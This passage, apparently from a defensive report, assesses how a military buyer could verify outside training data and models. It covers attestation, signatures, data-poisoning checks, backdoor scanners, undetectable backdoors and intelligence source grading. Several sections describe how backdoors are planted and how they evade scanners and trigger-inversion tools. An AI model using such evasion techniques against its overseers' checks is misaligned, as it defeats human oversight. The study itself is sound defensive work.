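Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly through training. Repeating 1 per cent of the updates gives a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of 300 falsified updates, but only about a 5 per cent chance of including one of five. An attacker who needed only a handful of poisoned updates would therefore probably escape detection. A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring more repetitions, at greater cost.

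The fast version also assumes that the trainer cannot copy or forge the disguised program that protects the signing process, even though it runs on the trainer's own machine. That assumption is hard to justify if the trainer works for a hostile intelligence service. In 2004, cryptographers broke a well-known early method of hiding keys inside software. Liu and Sharma's design can instead use stronger cryptographic protection, which is slower.

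The largest model Liu and Sharma tested was far smaller than today's leading language models. Vehicle detectors often have only tens of millions of parameters, so size should not prevent an army from using the method on its contractor's work. The verifier also needs the downloaded model the contractor starts from, and the army has it. But Liu and Sharma tested only language models, so someone would have to try the system on an image detector first.

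A zero-knowledge proof would require less trust in the trainer's machine. It is a mathematical proof that a calculation followed stated rules, and it does not reveal the private data involved. Liu and Sharma cite one system that takes just under a second per update for a network of 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving 100,000 updates would take about 28 hours, which is tolerable for a small classifier but not for a network thousands of times larger. *OVIG* (2026) also describes such proofs as too demanding for routine training of large models, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes work still at the stage of definitions and prototypes.

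Statistical methods that need less computation test for signs that a model has recently learned particular examples. They can support a claim that the trainer used the stated data, but Liu and Sharma found that one such method could not reliably detect extra data. A trainer could therefore use all the stated data and add poisoned examples that the method might miss.

The makers of the army's downloaded model probably kept none of the records that these systems need. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) instead tests finished weights for signs that one language model descends from another. This could expose a renamed model, but it would not distinguish a backdoored descendant from a clean one.

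None of these methods can show that the stated data is clean, and neither can full retraining.

### Hardware that vouches for a training run

Some processors can also provide the evidence, using a protected area called a trusted execution environment that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. For a training run, the statement could include the hashes of the training program, the footage and the resulting weights. The army would compare these with the hashes in the custody record and inspect the program to see what it does.

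Hardware attestation requires the army to trust the chip's manufacturer and to assume that the producer cannot extract the signing key from a machine in its own building. TEE.fail, an attack that academic researchers published in October 2025, extracted such keys from Intel server processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so attestation protects better against a remote intruder than against the producer, unless the army or another trusted party controls the building.

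This approach avoids repeating updates or constructing a mathematical proof, but it requires suitable processors, and encrypting data slows some work more than other work. A large training run would need protection across thousands of processors and the connections between them, and no developer of a leading model appears to have published attestation for an entire run. The vehicle classifier could be trained on a single machine, which would be much easier to protect.

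### The cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026

All these records depend on signatures that attackers cannot forge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

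US agencies had referred to the discoveries three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that a notice issued by the National Security Agency (NSA) alone sounded more serious than a joint statement in which three federal bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

Nobody outside the small group with access can tell whether the weaknesses affect model signatures. Sigstore commonly uses signatures based on elliptic curves, and the companies have not said whether that mathematics is safe. SHA-256 hashes are probably sound, because one post-quantum signature standard relies on hash functions of this kind. If the findings let someone alter a file without changing its SHA-256 hash, they would probably threaten that standard too.

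If attackers could break a signature algorithm, they could sign a corrupted model in the producer's name, and it would pass the army's check. Older signatures would also become less reliable, because an attacker could forge one and backdate it. But the announcement is not evidence that anyone has forged a signature, and it does not make any existing file less sound. If the army saved its own list of hashes when the files arrived and kept it out of reach of intruders, it can still check that the files have not changed since.

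The NSA (2026) told operators of national security systems to list where they rely on digital signatures and to speed up the move to post-quantum methods. Otto (2026) notes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that a deadline under the agency's list of approved algorithms falls on 1 January. In May 2025, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommended quantum-resistant signatures for training data.

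Producers will have to sign their existing datasets and models again. Before doing so, they should compare each file with a protected master copy. Otherwise, they may put a strong new signature on a file that somebody has already altered. Hardware attestation could take longer to fix. The NSA warns that cryptography built into a device may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase.

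## Testing data and models on receipt

Hashes and signatures cannot reveal corruption that happened before someone signed the files. The army has to look for it by testing the footage, the downloaded model and the finished classifier.

### Quarantine and file scanning

The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to put outside data on dedicated, isolated machines and move it to internal systems only after it passes a basic check. Models need the same treatment, because some of the later tests involve running them. The army should also keep an untouched copy of everything it receives, since routine cleaning can erase traces of an attack.

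A file scanner then searches for known malware and for code that could run when someone opens the file. The directorate recommends formats that hold only weights and cannot execute code, and says they rarely have significant downsides. It warns that some malicious files still pass the checks on popular sharing sites. Attackers can also split malware into pieces and hide them among a model's weights, which antivirus software may not scan. The army should also compare the model's settings and chat template with the maker's originals, since a malware scanner may not flag an altered template.

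Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats malware scanning as the first line of defence against code hidden in a model file, but scanning will not find a backdoor in the weights.

### Duplicates, outliers and wrong labels

Consecutive video frames are almost identical, so their labels should agree. If a vehicle is labelled a tank in frames 1 to 40, a truck in frame 41 and a tank again in frame 42, the label in frame 41 is probably wrong. A program can list every such change, but it will miss a tank that someone labelled as a truck in every frame.

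A program can find outliers by using a trained model to summarise each image as a list of numbers, then picking out images whose numbers are unlike those of others with the same label. Images labelled "truck" that share an odd coloured patch, for example, may form a separate group. This works less well when the attacker has made the poisoned data resemble clean data, as Draganov and colleagues did.

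Wrong labels are easier to find if the army has a classifier trained on its own images. It can run this classifier on the outside footage and list the frames where the answer differs from the label. But a classifier that is wrong 4 per cent of the time will wrongly flag about 400,000 of 10 million frames, and an attacker's 250 false labels would be hard to find among them. The check also misses clean-label poisoning, in which the labels are correct.

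An analyst eventually has to look at some of the images. Suppose that 250 of the 10 million frames are poisoned, the number of documents that was enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models. That is one frame in 40,000, so a random check of 10,000 frames will contain a quarter of a poisoned frame on average. The chance that it includes even one is about 22 per cent:

1 − (1 − 250/10,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.22

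If analysts recognise only half of the poisoned frames they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 12 per cent. For a sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned frame, it must contain about 120,000 frames. At ten seconds a frame, checking them would take one analyst about 42 eight-hour days.

A good filter makes poisoned frames much easier to find. Suppose a program flags the strangest 1 per cent of the frames, and these 100,000 include 200 of the 250 poisoned ones. A random check of 10,000 flagged frames would then contain about 20 poisoned frames. But if the attacker has made the poisoned frames look ordinary, only two or three will be flagged, and the chance that the check includes at least one will be about 22 per cent, as it would be without the filter.

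Custody records can narrow the search in the same way. If the record for one batch of 100,000 frames has a gap, the army should take most of its sample from that batch.

### Reference images and behavioural tests

A trusted reference set is a collection of images that the army recorded with its own sensors, had its own analysts label, and kept out of suppliers' reach. Such images may be scarce in war. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that any comparison with the reference data is invalid if someone has poisoned that data too.

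The army can compare the ally's footage with this set. If 12 per cent of vehicles in the reference images are tanks but only 6 per cent are in the ally's footage of the same area, someone may have deleted or relabelled tanks. The ally may instead have filmed when fewer tanks were there, so the difference is a reason to ask questions but does not prove tampering.

The army can also run the delivered classifier on the reference images and score each vehicle type separately. This should expose broad sabotage or a failure to recognise one type of tank, but small effects are harder to detect in small samples. For example, if the classifier normally misses 8 per cent of tanks, it should miss about two in 25 images of one type, but it would miss five or more by chance about one time in 20.

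Testers cannot use these scores to detect a trigger that is absent from the reference images. They can add stickers, stripes and painted patterns to the images and see whether the model's answers change, but they cannot try every pattern. A ten-by-ten patch of black or white squares has more than 10^30 possible patterns, so testers need a way to choose which ones to try.

### Searching for a trigger

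Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's answers. To test the answer "civilian car", a program adds a meaningless pattern to pictures of tanks and trucks, then adjusts the pattern step by step until the classifier labels nearly all of the pictures "civilian car". A large enough pattern will fool almost any classifier. If one answer needs only a tiny pattern and the others need much larger ones, the model may have a backdoor. Neural Cleanse, an early and influential tool, works this way.

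Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in IARPA's TrojAI competitions. Research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on models the teams had not seen. The table shows the best trigger-inversion AUC for each kind of task. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

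| Models tested | Years | Best AUC in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 2020–2021 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Image classifiers | 2022 | 0.86 |
| Object detectors | 2022–2023 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Models for text tasks, such as judging sentiment | 2021–2022 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Classifiers of network traffic | 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 2024 | 1.00 |

The object-detection result is the most encouraging for the army because object detection is the closest of the tasks to the army's own. But the scores come from the rounds in which trigger inversion worked acceptably, somewhat more than half of the total. The method assumes a small, consistent trigger. It can fail if several triggers lead to the same answer, or if the trigger looks like a natural part of the scene.

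Reese and colleagues also found that detectors easily overfitted to the models in one round. Many were very sensitive to changes in how the models were trained, such as a different learning rate. An army that wanted a detector for its own classifiers might therefore have to build many clean and backdoored classifiers to tune it. One TrojAI training set contained 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored.

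Less reliable backdoors can be harder to find, and an enemy with many tanks to hide may accept one that works only half the time. In the language-model round, every backdoor worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and four teams' detectors scored a perfect 1.00. The organisers later tried these detectors on a small set of models with less reliable backdoors. The scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. But in an earlier round with question-answering models, less reliable backdoors typically lowered the score by less than 0.05.

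A recovered trigger is often hard for people to interpret. One TrojAI team used image-generating AI to make recovered triggers clearer, and 100 people then tried to identify each one from eight options. They recognised a clownfish patch 92 per cent of the time, but four textures spread across the whole image only 5 to 27 per cent of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time. An analyst might therefore recognise a recovered sticker but not a recovered camouflage pattern.

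### Scanners for language models

Trigger inversion is harder with language models because a trigger can be any combination of words. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that extracts likely triggers from the model. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise their poisoned training examples.

The scanner prompts the model 510 times, under different settings, with only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and the model generates text from there. Some of this text repeats training examples, including poisoned ones. The scanner extracts recurring fragments and places each before ordinary questions. It looks for fragments that the model processes almost separately from the question, that make its output more predictable, and that change its usual answer. It then tests whether any of the ten best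 candidates makes the model misbehave.

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a backdoor making them repeat a fixed sentence, and five of the six that had a backdoor making them write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20 per cent. The researchers had planted the backdoors in 45 of the 47 poisoned models themselves, using two known types. The scanner's last step tests only for the fixed sentence and insecure code, so a user worried about other misbehaviour would have to write a new test.

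Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two earlier scanners on some of the same models, and both found fewer backdoors than the researchers had expected from the scanners' original publications. A buyer should expect a scanner to do worse on unfamiliar models than it did in its makers' own tests.

Some triggers are ideas, such as a customer expressing distress, which people can word in many ways. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked one of their backdoored models for the memorised examples that the Microsoft scanner needs and found only weak evidence of them.

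Their alternative compares the suspect model with a public model that they assume is clean. They train the public model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the public model should not learn the hidden behaviour. They then give both models a new set of prompts and rank the prompts by how much the two models' calculations differ. For a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, prompts related to the trigger ranked far higher than chance would predict.

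This method can help investigators find a suspicious subject, but it produces only a ranking, so they must still decide whether the model has a backdoor. The test set deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, on the reasoning that any large collection would contain some. However, a collection might contain no prompts close to an obscure trigger. In related work, *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports recovering meaning-based triggers from toy models but failing in more realistic settings.

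### Inspecting the weights

An assessor can also look for a backdoor without running the model. In TrojAI, some teams trained detectors to recognise statistical differences between the weights of clean and backdoored models. These detectors were fast and worked best on small models when the teams had comparable examples to train on. They should therefore suit a vehicle classifier better than a large language model.

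Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to identify the trigger itself. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's, leaving only the changes from fine-tuning. It then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers affect each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. Harmless fine-tuning also affects some words more than others, so Khilar compares the result with several clean fine-tuned versions of the same model and treats the word that stands out most as suspect. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 possibilities.

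On two small language models, the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It flagged two of six clean models when they were trained with a different recipe from the comparison models, but correcting for the size of the changes removed both false alarms.

Khilar then simulated an attacker who knew about the test and trained models to score low on it. The method failed on all eight of these models, although every backdoor still worked and accuracy on normal inputs was unchanged. The method's success rate against ordinary backdoors is therefore a poor guide to its performance against an attacker who knows about the test.

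The army could subtract the downloaded model from the contractor's version, since it has both. But an image classifier has no vocabulary to rank, so someone would have to adapt the method. Model size is another limit. Khilar cites work on detecting poisoned add-ons to language models in which the AUC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

False alarms can also make scanners hard to use. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies but no harmful action. An earlier version reacted to a harmless tutorial on encoding data as text. *TokenScanner* (2026) reports detecting 96.55 per cent of backdoored add-ons for image generators, but also flagging 10.95 per cent of clean ones. At that rate, if the army screened 1,000 clean add-ons, its analysts would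 have to investigate about 110.

### Comparing models trained on different subsets

The Australian Signals Directorate also suggests ensemble methods, in which developers train several models on different datasets or subsets and compare their answers. If one model's answers differ sharply from the others', its data may be corrupt.

Suppose nine analysts labelled the footage. The army could train nine classifiers, each on one analyst's frames, and run them all on the reference images. If one classifier repeatedly misclassifies a particular tank as a truck, the army should review that analyst's labels. Dividing the frames at random would work less well, because it would spread the false labels across all nine classifiers and might give them all the same fault.

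The comparison is poor at finding hidden triggers. Even if only one classifier has a backdoor, all nine will give similar answers until an input contains the trigger. If all nine started from the same downloaded model, they may share any backdoor it contained. The army can reduce that risk by starting some from a different producer's model. Training nine classifiers costs much more than training one, and the directorate accepts that this may be impractical when the risk is low.

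### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain backdoors cannot be found by any test whose running time stays manageable as the model grows.

Their first method works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a hidden calculation that checks whether the input contains a valid signature, for example in tiny variations of the pixel values. If it does, the model changes its answer. A tester without the private key could run the model on billions of images and have practically no chance of finding one that triggers the backdoor.

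This proof applies only to testers who can run the model but cannot look inside it. The army has the weights, so it might notice the hidden calculation. An enemy would also find this trigger hard to use on a battlefield, because paint on a tank cannot control the exact pixel values that a drone's camera records. The trigger is more dangerous if the enemy can alter the images before they reach the classifier.

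The second method hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure but secretly chooses numbers that should have been random. The proof applies to simple networks built on random features and relies on the unproven assumption that certain mathematical problems cannot be solved efficiently. An efficient solution to those problems would remove the guarantee.

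Later researchers extended the result to networks with more layers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe backdoored models so close in distribution to honestly trained ones that even a tester with unlimited computing power could barely tell them apart. The backdoor lets an attacker make large changes to an input while barely changing the model's output, which could help to hide a target. It requires a first layer of random weights that stay fixed during training, and strict limits on how much later layers stretch or shrink differences between inputs. Most vehicle detectors do not have such a first layer.

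The extension most relevant to the army is *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026). The researchers altered the final layers of ordinary, already trained image classifiers and added random noise to hide the changes. On one standard set of small images, the backdoor worked at least 93 per cent of the time, while accuracy on normal images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points. Three detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did little better than guessing.

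The proof shows that, if a statistical problem called Sparse PCA is hard, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise added. The army can still detect altered weights by checking them against the original publisher's hash. The proof is more worrying when the original publisher is the attacker, or when a contractor has a legitimate reason to change the weights.

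The guarantees hold only if the attacker controls the weights or the randomness in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can plant a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned data cannot get the same protection. For the backdoor to work, ordinary training must be able to learn the rule that separates triggered inputs from normal ones. A defender with as many labelled examples can repeat that training and learn the rule too.

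This is more encouraging for the ally's footage than for the downloaded model, but it does not give the army a ready-made test. The defender needs examples of triggered inputs, which an army that has just received the footage probably won't have. Kaneko's result also does not cover clean-label poisoning. The footage may therefore still contain a backdoor that the army cannot find in practice.

### What a clean scan is worth

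The value of a clean result depends on how likely a backdoor was before the scan, and on how often the scanner detects backdoors and raises false alarms. Nobody knows what share of models like the army's have a backdoor, but suppose it is 2 per cent. Of 1,000 such models, 20 would have a backdoor and 980 would be clean. A scanner with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag 49 of the clean models and pass the other 931.

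| Detection rate | Backdoored models flagged | Backdoored models passed | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 2 in 933, or about 0.2% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 in 941, or about 1.1% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 18 in 949, or about 1.9% |

With 90 per cent detection, a clean result makes a backdoor about nine times less likely. If the attacker has designed the backdoor around the scanner and detection falls to 10 per cent, the chance of a backdoor stays close to the initial 2 per cent. Khilar's failure on all eight models trained to evade the test suggests that 10 per cent is not too pessimistic. The middle row applies if the army thinks the attacker is as likely as not to have prepared for the scanner.

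Most alarms are also false at the 90 per cent detection rate. The scanner flags 67 models, and only 18 of them (27 per cent) have a backdoor. Its alarms would be correct far more often in the TrojAI competition. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025), almost half of the models in each TrojAI set have backdoors. If exactly half did, about 95 per cent of the alarms would be correct.

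A second scanner helps only if it can find backdoors that the first one misses. If two scanners each detect 90 per cent of backdoors and their misses are unrelated, passing both lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 2 per cent to about 0.02 per cent. If both look for small patches, a backdoor that responds to a camouflage pattern may pass both, and the second scan adds almost nothing. Reese and colleagues found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, which supports choosing scanners that work in different ways.

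An attacker also finds it harder to prepare for unknown tests. The army should therefore keep its reference images and choice of scanners secret from suppliers, and change them from time to time.

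## How intelligence services grade sources

Test results are evidence about an item, while records and audits are mostly evidence about its producer. Intelligence officers deal with the same two kinds of evidence when an informant sends in a report, and NATO forces have a standard system for recording both. People often call it the Admiralty code because the British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed it during the Second World War.

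An officer gives each report a letter for the reliability of its source and a number for the credibility of the information. The table shortens the definitions in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024), which takes them from military doctrine.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources agree |
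| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, and mostly valid reports | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, and some valid reports | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, and fits some other information |
| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, but some valid reports | 4 | Doubtfully true: possible, with no other information on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid reports | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
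| F | Cannot be judged: no basis for an opinion | 6 | Cannot be judged: no basis for an opinion |

Suppose an informant near a railway yard has sent reports for two years, and most have proved true. The informant now reports that 12 tanks arrived on Tuesday. Nobody else has seen them, but several other reports describe an armoured brigade moving into the area that week. An officer grades the source B and the information 2, so the report goes out as B2.

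The grade becomes B1 if a satellite image then shows the 12 tanks, or B5 if it shows the yard was empty on Tuesday. The letter stays at B in either case, because one report makes little difference to a two-year record.

NATO tells officers to judge reliability and credibility independently of each other, because an honest informant can be deceived and a habitual liar sometimes tells the truth. Independent judgments also prevent double counting. If an officer raises the credibility number because the informant is usually right, an analyst will count the informant's record twice, once in the reliability letter and again in the number.

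For the vehicle classifier, the letter would describe the ally and the number would describe one delivery of footage. If the ally's earlier deliveries were sound, but the army compares this one with the original sensor files and finds that someone has changed the labels, the footage would be graded B5. A dataset from an unknown uploader would get an F for its source, but it could still get a 2 if the army's analysts relabel a large sample and their labels match. With a single grade, both datasets could be rated "medium trust", even though the army should reject the first and might be able to use the second.

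### How officers use the scale

In practice, the letter and the number tend to match. Icard reviews a 1968 analysis of 695 graded reports from US Army field exercises. In 87 per cent of them, the two grades had the same rank, as in A1, B2 or C3. B2 alone accounted for 518 reports, about three-quarters of the total, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Reliable sources usually send credible information, so some matching is natural, but officers may also have been using B2 as a default.

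Officers also disagree about which grade to give. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a study of officers on an intelligence course. Their letter grades differed from the instructor's answer about 15 per cent of the time, and their number grades differed about 49 per cent of the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve the results.

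Samet then tested how people read the grades. He gave 37 US Army captains, who were finishing an intelligence course, a series of written tasks and repeated most of them two weeks later. In one task, the captains saw only a report's letter and estimated how likely the report was to carry each number. Ten followed the army's manual and treated the letter as no guide to the number. The other 27 expected the two to match, so they thought a report from a C source would most likely carry a 3. When Samet asked the captains directly, 24 said they could not truly make the two judgments independently.

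In another task, the captains estimated the chance that a report with a given grade was true. On average they gave A1 a 96 per cent chance, C3 60 per cent and E5 14 per cent. Dropping one step in credibility (the number) lowered their estimates about as much as dropping two steps in reliability (the letter). They gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38 per cent chance of being true, compared with about 75 per cent for a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1).

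The captains largely agreed on how to rank the grades, but not on what each one meant. When they saw only the letter C, for "fairly reliable", their estimates of the chance that the report was true ranged from 40 to 80 per cent. Even for "confirmed by other sources", their estimates ranged from 70 to 100 per cent. A commander who needs to be 75 per cent sure before acting could therefore act on a report that another commander would set aside after reading the same grade.

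David Mandel, Daniel Irwin and colleagues studied the question again in 2023 with small groups of intelligence analysts. Unlike Samet, they found no clear sign that analysts relied more on the number than on the letter when judging whether information was accurate. The results may differ because Samet's captains judged reports of an imminent attack, while these analysts saw grades with no report attached.

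The wording of the question also affects how analysts weigh the letter and the number. In a later experiment with 74 Canadian and British analysts, the two had roughly equal influence on most judgments, but the letter counted for more when the question was how trustworthy the information was. A form that asks whether the army trusts the ally's footage may therefore produce a grade for the ally rather than the footage. A better question would be how likely it is that someone has altered the footage.

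The grade "cannot be judged" (F or 6) causes a separate problem. According to Icard, Mandel and colleagues found that people treat A to C and 1 to 3 as favourable, D, E, 4 and 5 as unfavourable, and F and 6 as something in between. An officer who writes F means that there is no evidence about the source, but a reader may think the source is average. An army that made this mistake would prefer an unknown uploader to a producer with a poor record.

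### Proposed repairs

Samet suggested replacing both grades with one number, the probability that a report is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. This would remove the disagreement over what "possibly true" means, and 21 of his 37 captains favoured a single scale. However, a reader could not tell whether a report rated 50 per cent came from a good source with an unlikely story or a poor source with a plausible one. If the service later discovered the source was a fraud, nobody could tell from the number how far to lower it. Officers could keep both grades and write a probability beside each, which would remove most of the ambiguity without losing that information.

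Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that existing methods hide the subjective part of an assessment when they should guide it. They would replace rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines that depend on the context. Guidelines for a dataset could include questions that make no sense for an informant, such as who was able to overwrite the labels. However, grades will be hard to compare if assessors ask different questions.

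Icard keeps the letters and numbers but combines them differently. In his logic, an officer first judges the message's credibility by ranking how plausible it is in light of other information. Each reliability letter stands for a rule that adjusts this ranking to produce a final credibility score. Samet's results suggest that officers already start with credibility and then adjust for reliability. Icard mentions other proposals that use probabilities or subjective logic, a way of calculating with opinions that records uncertainty separately from belief.

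Icard checks his logic against a separate classification of messages by whether the content is true, false or indeterminate, and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise. For example, an honest source with false content has passed on misinformation, while a dishonest source can tell the truth by accident when trying to lie. The logic ranks the nine types in the same order as Icard does by ordinary reasoning. This agreement shows that the system is coherent, but it does not show that officers who used it would make fewer mistakes.

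The logic also fits data and models less well than it fits informants' reports. Other reports can often confirm or contradict what a message says, which is a good reason to give credibility more weight. But an army that inspects a million frames or a set of weights can easily miss a small, targeted change. Its evidence about the producer may then be stronger than its evidence about the item, so the letter, which grades the source, should count for more than it did with Samet's captains.

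Icard's ranking also places an honest source's false message above a dishonest source's true one, because the dishonest source means to deceive. That makes sense for a service deciding which sources to keep listening to, but for an army choosing training data, corrupted footage from an honest ally is worse than sound footage from a dishonest one.

### The American standard and its AI scorecard

The Admiralty code applies to raw reports. US agencies have a separate set of rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), for the finished analysis they write from such reports. The directive followed a 2004 law, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which required someone to be responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence was timely, objective and free of political influence. According to *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, the directive's second version dates from January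 2015 and contains nine standards of analytic tradecraft.

*Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards* (Blasch, Sung and colleagues, 2019) proposed holding AI systems to the same standards as human analysts. *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) set out the resulting checklist, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). An assessor rates the system on each standard from 0 (it provides no information to meet the standard) to 3 (it meets the standard). For example, a program that summarises documents can do well on "distinguishing" if it shows how many reports each summary came from and links to them.

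The scorecard's ratings draw on a form that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to evaluate human analysis. Outsiders cannot easily examine the rating scale used by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which issued the directive. *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound* (van Gelder, 2019) points out that the document describing that scale does not appear to be public.

*Certifiable Artificial Intelligence Through Data Fusion* (Blasch, Bin and Liu, 2021) adapts the nine standards to image classifiers, which makes its version the closest to the army's case.

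| Standard | What ICD 203 asks of an analyst | What the adapted scorecard asks of an image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, data and methods | Identify data sources, with metadata suitable for training and testing |
| Uncertainty | Express and explain uncertainty | Give measures such as the F1 score and false-alarm rate |
| Distinguishing | Separate evidence from assumptions and judgments | Separate collected from rendered images, and human from machine labels |
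| Alternatives | Analyse alternatives | Show other plausible identities for a target |
| Relevance | Address the customer's needs | Accommodate the customer's needs |
| Logic | Argue clearly and logically | Provide logical rules and statistical reasoning |
| Consistency | Explain any change from earlier judgments | Achieve the same results with similar data |
| Accuracy | Make accurate judgments | Relate results to the operating conditions |
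| Visuals | Use visual information where it helps | Support explanations, for example with heat maps |

Most of the scorecard concerns a system's outputs and how well it explains them. Only sourcing and distinguishing deal directly with inputs, and they mainly reward good description. A contractor could earn full marks for sourcing by accurately reporting that its images came from anonymous uploaders. It could also earn full marks with poisoned footage if it described the footage well and did not know it was poisoned.

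The scorecard's designers proposed in 2019 that AI products disclose some facts that matter for integrity: how people collected and labelled the data, which data trained the model, and the model's lineage and security. The original sourcing standard also covers possible "denial and deception", meaning an adversary's efforts to hide the truth or plant falsehoods. An assessor could extend that wording to data poisoning, but the version for image classifiers does not mention deception, and no row covers whether anyone has altered the data or the weights.

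### What the user tests found

Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, tested whether people place more trust in systems that score well on MAST. They built two versions of each of two systems, one designed to score high and the other low. The high-scoring versions gave users more information than the low-scoring ones, which worked more like black boxes. After using one version, participants rated it from 1 to 4 on each of the nine MAST standards, for a total between 9 and 36.

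The first system compared two photographs of a face and judged whether they showed the same person. Salehi and colleagues analysed results from 146 US airport security officers, half of whom used each version. The average MAST total was 26.5 for the high version and 21.0 for the low one. Officers who used the high version also reported more trust in it on one of two standard questionnaires and saw less risk in using it. But they were right 77 per cent of the time, against 75 per cent for the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. They also took two seconds longer over each decision.

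The second system summarised documents, and 23 analysts from the Department of Homeland Security used it to investigate a fictional terrorist threat. The high version again received better MAST ratings, averaging 27.8 against 19.9. Analysts who used the high version wrote slightly worse reports on average, but the groups were too small to conclude much from that difference.

With both systems, people who gave higher MAST ratings also tended to report more trust. More trust is useful if the system deserves it, but both versions of the face-matching program made similar errors and were right only about 60 per cent of the time on difficult pairs of photographs. The extra information therefore made officers more confident in the program without clearly improving their decisions.

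None of the participants had to detect tampering, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about integrity. But they suggest that if a contractor delivered a backdoored classifier with clear explanations and thorough documentation, users might trust it more than a clean one with poor documentation.

### From informants to data and models

An army can use the two-part grade for outside data and models with little change. The letter would summarise what the army knows about the producer, and the number what it knows about the item. The army could keep both beside the evidence grades for the producer's records, which show only how well each claim is supported. Blasch and colleagues' 2019 proposal also draws on ICD 206, a companion directive on sourcing, which covers a source's access, motives and possible bias. The army can assess the people who labelled its footage on the same points.

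The top credibility grade, 1, is harder to adapt because it depends on independent confirmation. Samet questioned what a 1 means when a few sources confirm one another's report of something highly improbable. This problem is worse with data and models because people can easily copy them. Two websites may offer identical images because one copied the other, and two classifiers may agree because both started from the same backdoored model. The army should check where each dataset or model came from before it treats their agreement as confirmation.

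The reliability letter is even harder to apply to outside data. An intelligence service can check an informant's past reports against events. If 40 of 50 were true, the officer has some basis for expecting about four in five of the next ones to be true. An army that has found no problems in ten datasets from an ally has a much weaker record, because it may have missed tampering. If it gave the ally an A for those deliveries, it would be treating its failure to find problems as proof that the data was sound.

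A backdoored model can build up an excellent record because it works normally until its input contains the trigger. A double agent can do the same by sending true reports for years before an important false one. But an intelligence service can question an informant about how they learned something, and it can look for changes in their behaviour, contacts or finances after an enemy recruits them. A model that arrives with a backdoor has the same weights when the trigger appears as it had before, so the army has no such change to detect.

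## Calculating a confidence measure from the evidence

After examining the ally's records, security, custody chain and footage, the army has dozens of findings. To decide whether to train on the footage, it needs a rule for combining them into one measure of confidence. The rule has to account for missing evidence and for the fact that one weak stage can undo several strong ones.

### Checklists and weak links

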